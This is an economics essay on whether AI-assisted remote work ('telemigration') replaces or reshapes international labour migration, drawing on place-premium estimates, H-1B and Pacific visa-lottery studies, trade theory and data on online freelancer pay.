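# Will Remote Work Made Easier by AI Replace or Reshape International Migration?

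## The question and the choice a worker faces

International labour migration is the movement of people who settle and work in another country. Many of them go because the same work pays far more in a rich country than in a poor one. Until recently, nearly everyone had to be in a rich country to earn its wages. Internet connections, hiring platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) that translates speech and text now let some people work for employers or clients abroad without leaving their own country. Economists disagree about how this affects migration. Remote work might remove the reason to move, or reach too few jobs to matter, or it could even help people leave.

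A software developer in Johannesburg can work for a South African firm, work from her flat for a client in London, or move to London. The second option is common enough in South Africa that the press has a name for it, "virtual migration". Khoza (2026), in *‘Virtual migration’ drains experienced tech workers from SA*, reports on a survey by the country's institute of IT professionals and describes experienced workers leaving the local market without leaving the country. In the same survey, 52% of South African enterprises outsourced IT work abroad. Khoza presents the drain as the cause of this outsourcing, but only 22.2% of employers named a lack of local skills as a reason for it, so the link looks weaker than Khoza suggests.

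### Telemigration and its neighbours

Richard Baldwin, a trade economist in Geneva, gave the name "telemigration" to living in one country while working remotely for an employer or client in another. In *Telemigration and Development*, Baldwin and Dingel describe it as "working from home when home is abroad".

Offshoring is a wider term than telemigration. It covers any transfer of work to another country, whether to a foreign branch, a contractor or a single freelancer. When a clothing company shifts its sewing to Bangladesh, the work goes offshore but nobody telemigrates, because the seamstress works in a local factory for a local boss. In an interview, eTrade for all's *Globalisation, Robotics and Pathways to Development*, Baldwin said that an earlier phase of globalisation sent factories across borders and the present one sends offices. An Indian call-centre agent who answers an American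 bank's customers but works for an Indian firm is a borderline case. She exports her labour but still earns an Indian wage, so her job counts as local when she weighs her own options.

UN DESA, the United Nations department that keeps the world's migration figures, counts people as international migrants if they have crossed a border and changed their country of residence, usually for at least 12 months (*International Migrant Stock 2024*, 2025). This statistical definition does not consider the reason for the move or the person's legal status. Telemigrants do not meet it because they have not moved to another country.

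A digital nomad takes an existing job to another country, often a cheaper one, while a telemigrant stays home and sells their work abroad. Most nomads are now salaried employees rather than freelancers, according to *A Third of Digital Nomads Work Abroad Without Their Boss's OK* (Mann, 2026), and governments have begun to count the days they spend in each place. A nomad who settles in another country for more than a year can become a migrant under the UN's definition, but the developer in Johannesburg does not become one by working for clients in London.

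### A rule for the choice

Comparing her three options requires adjusting for prices, because a London salary looks enormous in rand but much of it goes on London rent. Economists make this adjustment with purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion between currencies that accounts for local prices. If prices abroad are twice as high as at home, $90,000 spent there buys what $45,000 buys at home. The place premium is the ratio of what a worker earns in the richer country to what the same worker would earn at home, after this adjustment. Baldwin (2019), in *Digital technology and telemigration*, notes that an economics professor in Zurich earns about 20 times as much as one in Manila. That ratio is not a place premium, because it compares two different people and isn't adjusted for Swiss prices.

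With everything in home prices, the gain from moving is:

Gain = A − C − max(L, r × h)

A is a year's pay abroad. C is the cost of migrating, spread over the years the worker expects to stay. It includes fees, fares and weeks without wages, and can also include the amount she would pay to avoid living apart from her family. L is a year's pay in the best local job. For remote work, r is the hourly rate after platform fees and h is the number of hours she sells in the year. The expression max(L, r × h) is the larger of her local and remote earnings. She gains by moving if the result is above zero.

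As an invented example, suppose that the developer could earn $20,000 locally or the equivalent of $45,000 in London, that migrating costs her $5,000 a year, and that foreign clients pay $25 an hour.

| Hours sold in the year | Remote pay | Best option at home | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20,000 (local job) | $20,000 |
| 600 | $15,000 | $20,000 (local job) | $20,000 |
| 1,200 | $30,000 | $30,000 (remote job) | $10,000 |
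| 1,800 | $45,000 | $45,000 (remote job) | −$5,000 |

Below 800 hours the remote option makes no difference, because the local job still pays better. Between 800 and 1,600 hours each extra hour takes $25 off the gain from moving. Past 1,600 she does better at home. Her hourly rate is the same in every row, so a high advertised rate says little until one knows how many hours a freelancer can fill. The place premium is also the same throughout, at 2.25, since it compares London with the local job and leaves remote work out. (The rule is a simplification. Plenty of people keep a local job and freelance in the evening, which raises the home side a little further.)

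Remote work appears only on the home side of the rule, where the worker takes the better of local and remote pay. A new remote option can't make staying home pay less, so for a worker who takes pay rates as given, it can only lower the gain from moving or leave it unchanged. Remote work on a large scale might also change pay rates, which would probably reduce the gain further. Telemigrants competing for London's work would hold down pay there, and Johannesburg firms losing staff to foreign clients would have to raise pay to keep them.

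AI is different because it can change every term, and in either direction. It may raise or cut demand for the developer's occupation in London, which changes A. Translation tools may make it easier to apply for a job and settle in a foreign country, which lowers C. A local firm that becomes more productive with AI can afford a higher L. The remote terms are the most uncertain, because AI that helps with translation and drafting lets workers reach clients who would once have turned them away, but AI that does the whole task leaves them fewer hours to sell. Sandle (2026), in *International hiring shifts from coders to commercial leaders as AI reshapes expansion*, reports from employment data that firms hiring abroad for the first time are now less likely to start with a software engineer and more likely to start with a senior leader or a salesperson. This finding covers only first hires, so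 the total number of engineers hired abroad could still be growing.

Remote work can shrink the gain from moving without reducing the number of migrants. It substitutes for migration if it leads fewer people to move, and complements migration if it leads more people to move. Many people who would gain a lot by moving stay where they are because they have no visa or cannot afford the journey. A year of remote work for foreign clients could provide the savings, and perhaps an employer willing to sponsor the visa. The developer would then gain $10,000 from moving instead of $20,000, but she would be able to move.

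### How many people move

UN DESA estimates that the world had 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7% of its population, up from 154 million, or 2.9%, in 1990. The United States hosted the most, 52.4 million, followed by Germany with 16.8 million and Saudi Arabia with 13.7 million. The UN's migration agency, IOM, still uses the 2024 global estimate in its *World Migration Report 2026*.

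These figures are stocks. They count everyone living abroad at a given moment, including people who moved decades ago. The yearly flow is much smaller and has grown faster. News.at's *Jährliche weltweite Migration hat sich seit 2000 fast verdreifacht* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* that put the flow at 13 million people in 2000 and about 35 million in 2023, a rise that population growth does not explain. Any effect of remote work would appear first in the flow and take years to show in the stock.

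Not all migrants work. The latest worldwide estimates, from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO, 2024), put 167.7 million migrants in the labour force in 2022, 155.6 million with jobs and 12.1 million looking for one. The count leaves out seasonal workers and people who commute across a border. Those migrants made up 4.7% of the world's labour force, and 68.4% of them were in high-income countries, according to DevelopmentAid's summary of the same estimates, *International migrants are vital force in the global labour market*.

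The decision rule fits some of these people badly. UN DESA counted 51.7 million migrants, about one in six, who had fled across a border from persecution, conflict or violence. A remote job does not protect people from those dangers. For others, who moved to join a husband or a parent, pay was only part of the reason.

### Where the idea came from

The debate began over jobs in rich countries. In February 2004 N. Gregory Mankiw, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, described offshoring as a new form of the gains from trade, and politicians of both parties attacked him. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder thought Mankiw's economics were sound but that he badly underestimated the scale of offshoring. In *Fear of Offshoring*, Blinder (2005) defined offshoring as the migration of jobs "but not the people performing them", and predicted a third industrial revolution,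 after the shifts from farm to factory and from factory to services.

Economists used to call something tradable if it could be put in a box. *Offshoring* (Blinder, 2006) argues that once information could travel as cheaply as boxes, the test became whether a service loses quality when delivered electronically. It calls services that keep their quality impersonal and the rest personal. This division does not follow education levels. Taxi drivers and airline pilots both provide personal services, while typists and security analysts both face competition from India. Blinder expected technology to turn more personal services into impersonal ones, and not the reverse, but acknowledged that the evidence was thin at the time, with fewer than a million American service jobs lost to offshoring.

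In *Virtual Migration* (2006), the sociologist A. Aneesh studied Indian programmers who worked for the American software industry, at offices in Delhi, Gurgaon, Noida and New Jersey. Aneesh compared two ways for an American company to use an Indian programmer. "Body shopping" brought the programmer to New Jersey, while in virtual migration the programmer stayed in India and the labour went to America over a data link. The visa and the data link are two ways to get the same labour, and choosing between them is very nearly the choice in the decision rule.

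Baldwin's 2019 book *The Globotics Upheaval* turned this into a forecast. The title combines globalisation and robotics because Baldwin expected office workers in rich countries to face competition from foreign workers and software at the same time, and to lose jobs faster than new ones appeared. The mechanism is arbitrage, meaning that companies buy from cheaper countries when the cost difference exceeds the cost of trading. Pay gaps for office work had always been huge, but so had the cost of working with people abroad. Baldwin named four developments that were cutting that cost. Companies had reorganised for domestic telecommuting, online platforms let them find and pay freelancers, machine translation had improved sharply, and video and telepresence robots made distant colleagues seem nearer. Baldwin concluded that service exports from emerging markets would "explode in coming years".

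Baldwin said in an interview that Nelson published as *Globots and telemigrants* that telemigrants are substitutes for migrants, and that a country that wants to keep foreigners out "can have the work without the workers". Baldwin's example was Japan, where telemigrants could teach English or help with childcare. Teaching English remotely seems plausible, but Blinder listed childcare among the services that need someone in the room, and it is hard to see how a remote worker could do physical tasks such as changing a nappy.

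The predicted surge in telemigration was slow to arrive. Social Europe's *Globalisation, telemigrants and working conditions* cites a study by Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, who re-examined the occupations Blinder had identified as exposed and found no widespread offshoring. Firms had mostly used the new tools to hire remote workers inside the United States. Baldwin also became more cautious, at least in a paper with Dingel. They concluded from trade data ending in 2019 that telemigration started from too low a base to transform poor countries "unless something radical changes".

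Generative AI, which writes, translates and codes on request, looked to some economists like the radical change. In *Virtual migration*, a Project Syndicate essay, Frey (2025) argued that it could combine with remote-work platforms to let people in poorer countries serve customers in rich ones. Frey expected this to speed up growth, ease some of the pressure on rich countries with ageing populations, and narrow income gaps between countries. The essay starts from the fact that nearly half the world lives on less than $6.85 a day, or about $2,500 a year. Even badly paid online work could pay more than that for someone who found enough hours, but finding them is difficult, and many people that poor lack the schooling or the internet connection to try. The relief for ageing countries is also limited, because much of what they need is in-person work such as nursing and home care.

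Baldwin (2026) told a conference in May 2026 that cross-border remote work was booming and that language models sharply reduce the cost of spreading skills to emerging economies.

### The positions today

Baldwin and Frey hold that AI and remote work together will bring rich-country jobs to people who would otherwise have had to move for them. Sceptics, supported by Ozimek's findings and Baldwin and Dingel's calculation, answer that too little work crosses borders to noticeably affect migration.

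Others doubt that the remote jobs will last. The Spanish business school IESE (2026) argues that generative AI could reverse the offshoring of routine knowledge work, because call centres and similar offices do the kind of work that software automates first. *Globotics and development when manufacturing is jobless and services are tradeable* openly assumes that digital technology greatly lowers the cost of trading services and hardly reduces the labour they need. Much of the dispute depends on whether this is true. If it is, the developer in Johannesburg gets more clients, but if AI replaces labour faster than it lowers barriers to trade, she loses the ones she has.

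Another view is that migration and remote work grow together. Khanna and Morales (2017) found that the H-1B, the main temporary American visa for skilled foreigners, drew Indians into computer science and helped shift IT production from the United States to India. In this case, the prospect of migration helped the offshore industry grow. This is evidence against treating migration and remote work as simple rivals, but it does not show that remote work leads more people to move abroad.

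## How much workers gain by moving, and why

How much of a London salary a developer in Johannesburg could earn remotely depends on why London pays more. If developers are scarce in London, a client there can hire her remotely instead. If being in London makes her more productive, she can't earn the full salary from Johannesburg. Economists have measured the gain from moving in many countries, but the best evidence on its cause comes from the personnel records of one Indian company.

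### Comparing like with like

Comparing the average wage of Indians in America with the average wage in India usually exaggerates the gain from moving, because emigrants tend to have more schooling than the people who stay. *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2016) instead compares workers with similar schooling. It combines American census records with wage surveys from 42 developing countries, covering about two million workers in all, to estimate what a man in his late thirties with nine to twelve years of schooling earned in the United States and in his home country. It excludes migrants who arrived before age 20, so that both groups received most of their schooling in the home country. After adjustment for prices, the man in the United States earned 4.5 times as much as his counterpart at home in the median country.

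Two men of the same age and schooling can still differ in drive or talent, and perhaps the one who emigrates would have earned more anywhere. Surveys don't record such traits. Clemens and colleagues inferred their likely effect from the traits that surveys do record, using a formula from the economist Emily Oster. With the pay ratio in logarithms, it is:

corrected estimate = b₁ − δ × (b₀ − b₁) × (M − F₁) / (F₁ − F₀)

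Here b₀ is the estimate before accounting for schooling, age and sex, and b₁ is the estimate afterwards. F₀ and F₁ are the shares of wage variation explained in the two cases. M is the share that a complete list of traits would explain, and δ is how strongly migrants differ in unrecorded traits compared with recorded ones. If schooling, age and sex explain a lot of the variation in wages but accounting for them barely changes the estimate, accounting for unrecorded traits probably would not change it much either. Clemens and colleagues set δ at 1 and M at 1.3 times F₁, then tried a harsher test with M at twice F₁.

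| Home country | Pay ratio, similar men | After correction | After harsher correction | Minimum gain a year (PPP dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 16.3 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 16,611 |
| Haiti | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 4,742 |
| Vietnam | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 15,432 |
| India | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 14,317 |
| Philippines | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 9,980 |
| Mexico | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 10,523 |
| Morocco | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 5,876 |

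The dollar gains correspond to the first correction, which gives the median country a ratio of 3.95. Clemens and colleagues call these corrected ratios lower bounds on the place premium. Most stay above 1 under the harsher test, but Haiti's falls below 1, which would mean that moving might not raise pay at all. The correction raised Yemen's ratio to 16.4. Reviews often quote that number as the top of the range, though it is an upper bound, according to a footnote in the paper. Yemen's survey also recorded pay after tax, while the American census recorded pay before tax, which widens the gap a little.

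The bounds hold only if δ is no larger than 1. To check this, Clemens and colleagues gathered eleven studies that recorded migrants' pay before they left. Micronesians bound for the United States had the largest hidden advantage, having earned 36% more than similar people who stayed. Mexican emigrants had earned less than similar Mexicans who stayed, so the uncorrected ratio for Mexico may be too low.

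The estimates have also changed between versions. *The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008) found a ratio of 2.7 for Bolivia, the median country, after every adjustment. The 2016 version put the lower bound for Bolivia at 4.9. The 2008 figure also included a deduction for the unpleasant side of living abroad, so the two are not quite comparable, but a lower bound so far above the earlier best estimate shows how much depends on the method. The journal version (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2019) kept the 2016 method and put the average gap for low-skilled men above $13,700 a year.

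All these wages date from around 2000. Pay in India and Vietnam has since grown faster than pay in America, so their ratios are probably lower today.

### What visa lotteries add

Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, conclude that workers who move from developing to high-income countries commonly earn four to five times as much as before, a gain of 300 to 400%. Their review includes evidence from visa lotteries, along with related evidence. Because chance decides who wins a lottery, winners and losers should have the same hidden traits on average.

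The migration lottery that economists have followed longest let Tongans settle in New Zealand, with odds of about one in ten. Yang and colleagues put the gain from New Zealand's Pacific lotteries at fourfold to fivefold. The economists who ran the Tongan surveys reported somewhat less in a column for CEPR, a European economists' network. Migrants' pay rose by 263% in the first year. About a decade later the gain was 271%, or NZ$340 a week more than the NZ$126 that lottery losers earned in Tonga. Over a working life and retirement, the gain was worth at least US$237,000 in present value.

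If Tongan migrants earned more in New Zealand because they slowly picked up local skills, their advantage should have grown over the decade, but it hardly did. They also took lower-status jobs than they had held in Tonga, and their occupational status never recovered, so their own qualifications cannot explain why they earned nearly four times as much.

The same lottery provides a check on survey comparisons. According to the CEPR column, even the best methods of matching migrants to similar non-migrants overstated the Tongan gain by at least 20%, and Clemens and colleagues put the error at 33% in their table. Correcting their unadjusted median of 4.5 for a 33% overstatement gives 3.4, slightly below their lower bound of 3.95.

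Gains within Asia are smaller. In *Returns to International Migration*, Mobarak, Sharif and Shrestha (2023) traced applicants five years after a Bangladeshi government lottery for temporary jobs in Malaysia and found that migrants' earnings had tripled. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, Indian construction workers who went to the United Arab Emirates doubled their incomes, but fees and the physical and psychological strain of the work offset a substantial part of the gain. Given these results, a typical gain of 200 to 300% seems easier to defend than the review's 300 to 400%. Even a 200% gain is far larger than the 10 to 30% rise in incomes that counts as a success for a development programme.

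People with degrees gain the most money by moving. Top academic achievers from Ghana and several Pacific islands earned $35,000 to $79,000 more a year by emigrating, according to a study that Yang and colleagues cite. People with degrees are also among the most likely to have skills that an employer could use remotely.

### How large a gap people will live with

Most workers who could triple their pay by moving never do, and visas are an obvious reason. Clemens and colleagues looked at places whose people can move to a richer area without a visa. Puerto Ricans and Guamanians are American citizens, and the pay ratio between the mainland and their islands was only 1.3 to 1.5. The uncorrected ratio was 14.2 for nearby Haiti and 4.5 for the Philippines, which is about as far from America as Guam. The ratio between West and East Germany fell to 1.3 within a few years of the border opening, and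 the ratio between mainland France and its overseas territories is 1.2 to 1.4.

Clemens and colleagues conclude that visa rules probably account for much of the larger gaps. They acknowledge that Puerto Rico, which receives large social security payments, and Guam, which hosts American military bases, are unusual. Where people can move freely, many still stay when they could earn 30 to 50% more elsewhere, presumably because they value their families and surroundings. If other workers feel the same way, a remote job that pays about two-thirds of the foreign wage in real terms could be enough to keep them at home.

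### Scarcity or productivity

Trade theory offers two explanations for why pay differs between countries, and they lead to opposite predictions about remote work. Robert Mundell published one in 1957, building on work by Bertil Ohlin. Samuelson (1948) credits Ohlin with the result that trade in goods can be "a partial substitute for factor mobility", meaning the movement of labour and capital. Mundell assumed that every country has the same technology. Under that assumption, labour is cheap where it is plentiful and expensive where it is scarce.

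Suppose programmers everywhere can write two software modules a month. In the rich country programmers are scarce and a module sells for $2,000, while in the poor country it sells for $1,000. Programmers therefore earn $4,000 a month in the rich country and $2,000 in the poor one. Once modules can cross the border freely, rich-country buyers order from the poor country until the price is the same in both, say $1,400. Programmers now earn $2,800 wherever they live and have no reason to move. If the rich country puts a tariff on modules, the pay gap reopens and people start to migrate again. Mundell's example involved capital crossing borders, but the logic is the same for labour. In this account, remote work is a form of trade, so more remote work means less migration.

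Markusen (1983), in *Factor movements and commodity trade as complements*, dropped the assumption that countries have equal technology. Suppose modules trade freely at $1,000, but a programmer completes four a month in the rich country and two in the poor one. Monthly pay is again $4,000 in the rich country and $2,000 in the poor one. Further trade cannot close this gap, because modules already sell for the same price in both countries. A programmer who moves to the rich country doubles her output, and the rich country exports more modules than before.

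In the full version of Markusen's model, two countries have the same mix of labour and capital, but one has better technology in one industry. That country specialises in the industry and exports its products, which raises the pay of whichever factor the industry uses most. If that factor is labour, workers move in, the industry expands and exports grow, so trade and migration rise together. Lower trade barriers strengthen the cycle, because the industry can sell to more of the world and offer workers higher pay.

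Markusen's conclusion may also depend on how open the economy is initially. In *Substitution in Markusen's Classic Trade and Factor Movement Complementarity Models*, Schiff (2006) revisited the models and found that trade and migration are complements when trade barriers are low but substitutes when they are high. Barriers to trade in services are still high in most occupations. If Schiff's result for tariffs carries over to services, the early growth of remote work would reduce migration and later growth might increase it.

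Neither account fully covers remote work, because a telemigrant may use some of the foreign country's advantages without going there. For example, she can log in to a London firm's systems and follow its methods from abroad, although she cannot overhear conversations in its office. If she can get most of London's advantage remotely, remote work can close the pay gap even if Markusen's account is right.

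Lotteries like Tonga's cannot show which of the two theories is right, because both predict that a Tongan who moves to Auckland will immediately earn more. A better test would look at workers whose output already crosses borders at almost no cost. If scarcity fully explained the pay gap, trade should have equalised these workers' pay across countries long ago.

### One firm and two lotteries

Software comes close to meeting that condition. In the early 2000s, the average American programmer earned nearly eleven times as much as the average Indian one, a gap of about $71,000 a year in 2009 dollars. After adjusting for prices, the American still earned 4.4 times as much. In *The Effect of International Migration on Productivity*, Clemens (2012) asked how much of that gap was due to location alone.

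US visa lotteries created a natural experiment. The government could issue only 65,000 of the main category of H-1B visas a year, and in April 2007 it received 123,480 applications in two days. Officials drew lots to decide which to process, and did so again in April 2008. Clemens obtained personnel records from a large Indian software company, to which he gave the pseudonym Anaamika Systems, for all 14,799 people it had entered in the two lotteries. Their average age was about 25. The company had usually assigned each applicant to a client's project before the draw. Winners went to America to work at the client's office, while losers worked for the same client from India.

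Clemens compared the pay of lottery winners and losers in June 2009. Many winners were in India then, waiting for a project or back from one, and some losers had gone abroad by other routes. He therefore divided the pay difference between the two groups by the difference in the share working abroad. In the 2007 group, winners earned $43,834 on average and losers $31,194, while 58.3% of winners and 36.6% of losers were outside India. Dividing the pay difference of about $12,640 by 0.217 gives roughly $58,200 as the effect of working abroad for people who went because they won the lottery. For the 2008 group, the effect was about $54,900.

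At market exchange rates, working abroad multiplied pay by 5.6 in one group and 6.3 in the other. Adjusted for prices, the place premium was 2.1 to 2.4. That is much smaller than the premium of 5.9 for Indian men with less schooling, perhaps because selling software to America had already raised programmers' pay in India. If so, some of what Mundell predicted had already happened.

Economists usually quote the finding that location explains about three-quarters of the pay gap between American and Indian programmers. This figure comes from dividing the effect of working abroad on pay by the $71,000 gap, which gives 77 to 82%. Adjusted for prices, the share is 62 to 63%. Both shares are approximate because the overall gap comes from a separate survey of different workers, and the estimated effect includes everyone working outside India, such as staff in Britain and Switzerland.

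Winners who were in India earned only slightly more than losers there, 1.8% more in the 2008 group and 3.2% more in the 2007 group. Some of these winners had not yet gone abroad, so Clemens calculated upper limits of 3.5% and 6.3% for the effect of foreign experience. If winners had learned valuable skills in America, they should have kept more of the gain after returning. The result fits with the higher pay coming from the place where they worked. But it may be misleading, because staff who learned the most may have left for better jobs elsewhere and dropped out of the records. If the result holds, a worker using the decision rule would count the higher pay only for the years she expects to spend abroad.

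### From pay to productivity

High pay does not prove high productivity here, because American law requires employers to pay H-1B workers the prevailing wage for their occupation, which could have produced part of the gap. Clemens therefore looks at what clients paid Anaamika, which was about $75,000 a year more for a worker on site than for one in India, or roughly 1.3 times the difference in the workers' pay. Nearly every team with people on site also had people in India, so a client could have saved that money by moving a job to India. Clemens infers that a worker on site must have been worth at least that much more to the client.

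This is persuasive only for the jobs that clients chose to have done on site. Winners tended to do high-level design at the client's office, while losers wrote code in India. Clients almost never paid to have long stretches of code written at their offices. The records that show the value of being on site for design therefore also show that coding could be done remotely. The pay difference reflects a change of task as well as place, although winners could do the better-paid task only because they were on site.

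The $75,000 also depends on how few people could come. In Clemens's model, the visa quota keeps the pay of Indians on site high. With more visas, clients would have brought people over for less valuable tasks, and the premium would have fallen. The figure is therefore partly a scarcity price of the kind Mundell described, because programmers who could work in the client's office were scarce even though software trades freely.

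Departures from the company could also have skewed the estimate. By June 2009, 13.7% of those in the lotteries had left the company. In the 2007 group, 24.9% of losers had left, compared with 15.8% of winners. If the losers who left had found much better jobs, the true gain from going abroad would be smaller. Clemens recalculated the effect assuming that the extra leavers were all in India, all in America, or all in other countries, and got estimates from about $54,800 to $62,800. Even if leavers who stayed in India earned 50% more than their old pay, the effect was still about $54,000. Anaamika did not appear to compensate losers with faster raises, though it promoted them very slightly more often in the 2007 group.

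A bigger limitation is that the study covers only one company, one occupation and one visa. Anaamika found the projects, paid the fares and hired people with excellent English, so its staff faced few of the usual expenses and difficulties of migrating. Clemens warns against applying the numbers to other firms, even within the software industry.

### What presence supplied, then and now

Clemens draws on earlier research about the Indian software industry to list four things that made it hard to do more of the work from India. Long-distance communication with clients lost nuance, and time zones slowed the back-and-forth. Clients worried about the security of their data and designs, and complex software was difficult to specify in a contract.

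The tools of 2026 help with some of these problems more than others. Video calls, shared screens and automatic meeting notes have made communication easier, though a remote designer still misses what people say outside meetings. No tool can remove the time difference between Delhi and New York, but the difference is smaller for some pairs of countries. Johannesburg, for example, is only an hour or two ahead of London. A client can protect data by having remote staff work on the client's servers. The contract problem shrinks if the client employs the worker directly instead of buying a finished product from an outsourcing company, because an employer can change instructions as the work goes on.

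AI translation would have done little for Anaamika's staff, who already spoke excellent English and still earned about a sixth as much in India as they could abroad. Good translation removes a serious obstacle for a programmer in Vietnam or Brazil who speaks no English, but this evidence suggests it only moves her closer to the position of an Indian programmer in 2009, who had no language barrier and still faced a large pay gap.

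Remote work could remove the gain from moving without matching foreign pay, because a remote worker spends her pay at home prices. By Clemens's figures, prices in Delhi are about 38% of those in New York. In the 2007 group, someone in India earned about $12,700 a year and would have earned about $71,000 abroad. She could buy as much in Delhi with roughly $27,000, so her pay at home would have to rise by about $14,000, a quarter of the increase from working abroad. She would need a larger raise if she would send much of her foreign pay to her family, since that money is also spent at Indian prices, and a smaller one if she would give up a lot of income to avoid living apart from them.

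## What remote workers earn

In 2009, a remote job in Delhi had to pay an Indian programmer roughly $27,000 a year to match foreign pay. Whether remote work can pay that much depends on the hourly rate foreign clients offer and how many hours they buy. Most evidence comes from online labour platforms such as Upwork, because rates, job histories and reviews are public there, while contracts between a firm and a remote employee are usually private.

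### How freelancers and clients agree on pay

A freelancer creates a profile and posts an hourly rate in dollars. Clients can search the profiles and invite people to apply, or post a job with a budget and wait for applications. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) studies a platform where each applicant pays a fee, writes a cover letter and names a price that other applicants cannot see. The price can be above or below the budget, but the platform does not allow bids under $3 an hour or $5 for a fixed-price job. The client sees each bid next to the applicant's number of completed jobs and success rate, and the two sides rarely haggle after that. When the job ends, they rate each other publicly.

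The platform bills the client, pays the freelancer and keeps a percentage. Freelancers' posted rates are a good guide to what they charge. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2023) found that freelancers charged on average only 2% less than their posted rates. However, about half of the jobs in its data paid a fixed price, and nobody recorded the hours for those jobs.

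### Pay follows the worker's country

Brinatti and colleagues collected the public profiles of 100,023 freelancers in 183 countries from one of the largest platforms in January 2019 and November 2020. They kept only people who had completed a profile and earned something. In 87% of the jobs, the worker and the client were in different countries. Most clients (88%) were in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and most workers (70%) were outside it.

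The median freelancer asked for $18 an hour. Indian freelancers earned, on average, about a third of what American freelancers earned. The worker's country accounted for 31% of the variation in pay, more than occupation, experience, test scores and ratings combined. The client's country accounted for less than 1%.

Pay rose with income per person in the worker's country, with an elasticity of 0.22, so freelancers from a country 1% richer earned about 0.22% more. At that elasticity, freelancers from a country one-tenth as rich as the United States would earn about 60% of American pay (10 to the power of −0.22), and those from a country one-thirtieth as rich, roughly India's position at the time, would earn a little under half. Indian freelancers actually earned a third. Even so, pay on the platform was much more equal across countries than income was. That fits Mundell's argument that trade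 narrows pay gaps, but a large gap remained even though delivering the work costs almost nothing.

Differences in time zone, distance, language and legal system did not explain why freelancers in richer countries asked for more. Part of the difference arose because better-paying clients hired more in rich countries. Among freelancers working for the same client, the elasticity fell to 0.15. Within the United States, freelancers in richer states also asked for more, with an elasticity of 0.26, which clients' wariness of foreigners can't explain.

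Pay varied less between countries in the occupations where American clients most often hired abroad. Foreign freelancers received 93% of these clients' spending on technical support and 24% of their spending on corporate law, although all of this work was remote.

### What exchange rates show

*The State of Remote Working Research*, from the economics newsletter arpitrage, suggests three possible reasons why foreign freelancers are paid less. They may be less productive, they may be just as good but accept less because local jobs pay less, or hiring abroad may carry a greater risk of attracting poor applicants.

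Exchange rates help to separate the effect of skill on remote pay from the effect of local alternatives. Suppose the rupee loses 10% of its value against the dollar. An Indian programmer is as skilled as before, but the salary she could earn locally is now worth 10% less in dollars. Her dollar rate for remote work should stay the same if it depends only on skill, but fall if her local alternatives matter.

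Brinatti and colleagues studied 88,399 changes in freelancers' hourly pay between 2012 and 2020. A 10% fall in a country's currency lowered its freelancers' dollar pay by about 2%, but because each dollar bought more local currency, their pay in that currency rose by about 8%. Ordinary salaries barely react to exchange rates in the short run.

The model behind the test assumes that people work remotely only if it pays them more than a local job. Leaving out terms for skill and demand, it gives:

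log of remote pay = θ / (ρ + θ) × log of local pay + other terms

Here θ measures how readily people switch into remote work when it pays more, and ρ measures how readily clients replace workers from one country with workers from another. If clients saw no difference between countries, ρ would be infinite and local pay would have no effect on remote pay. The exchange-rate result implies that the fraction is about 0.2, so ρ is about four times θ. Clients therefore switch between countries fairly easily, but local pay still affects what remote workers earn.

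This estimate is close to the 0.22 from the comparison between countries, so local alternatives could explain nearly all of that pattern. The match is only suggestive, because it relies on currencies moving independently of freelancers' productivity and of demand for their work, which earlier research supports for short periods. Posted rates, which many freelancers left unchanged, also responded much less than actual pay, with an elasticity of 0.08.

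If the model is right, the pay advantage of remote work shrinks as a country develops, because doubling local pay would raise remote pay by only about 15%.

Freelancers' pay also depends heavily on what their competitors charge. When average pay in a field such as design or writing changed by 10%, an individual's pay changed by about 7.4%. To separate cause from effect, Brinatti and colleagues used the fact that each field draws on a different mix of countries, whose currencies and prices move differently. Pay changes in an unrelated field had no clear effect, which is consistent with competition. In their model, if a country that supplies 30% of a field's labour cuts its rates by 10%, pay elsewhere in the field falls by about 2.2%. Pay in a field could therefore fall if it attracts a large number of new freelancers.

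### An Indian programmer's three options

The following example is an illustration rather than an estimate. It combines the Indian freelancers' one-third rate with the salaries that Clemens used for the pay gap between American and Indian programmers. In 2009 dollars, programmers earned about $78,400 a year in the United States and $7,200 in India. In PPP dollars, those salaries come to about $80,800 and $18,500. (The American figure differs slightly because the price data and the wage data come from different years.)

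Suppose an Indian programmer sells full-time hours to foreign clients at a third of American pay:

- Remote pay at market exchange rates: $78,400 ÷ 3 ≈ $26,100
- What a dollar buys in India compared with America: $18,500 ÷ $7,200 ≈ 2.6 times as much
- Remote pay in PPP dollars: about $67,200
- Share of the pay gap closed: (67,200 − 18,500) ÷ (80,800 − 18,500) ≈ 78%

A remote worker in India would close most of the gap while charging a third of the American rate, because she pays Indian prices. The share she closes falls quickly if she sells fewer hours.

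| Share of full-time hours sold | Remote pay (PPP dollars) | Better option in India | Extra pay from moving, before migration costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $67,200 | Remote work | $13,500 |
| 75% | $50,400 | Remote work | $30,300 |
| 50% | $33,600 | Remote work | $47,100 |
| 25% | $16,800 | Local job | $62,200 |

The remote worker would earn more in the local job if she worked less than about 28% of full-time hours remotely, or 11 hours in a 40-hour week. People who can move freely often stay at home if they can earn about two-thirds of the foreign wage without moving. She would earn that much by working remotely for about 80% of full-time hours.

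These salaries date from 2002, and Indian programmers' pay has probably risen relative to American programmers' since. If her local job paid twice as much and nothing else changed, she would need to sell 55% of full-time hours to match it. The example may also overstate what clients pay. American freelancers earn about as much per hour as American employees, but their rates vary less between occupations, so a highly paid programmer might charge less as a freelancer than she would earn in a job. Freelancers also pay for their own equipment and holidays.

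### Finding enough hours

Few freelancers sell close to full-time hours. In Brinatti and colleagues' data, the median freelancer had earned $4,000 in total since joining the platform. At the median rate of $18 an hour, that is about 220 hours, or less than six weeks of full-time work.

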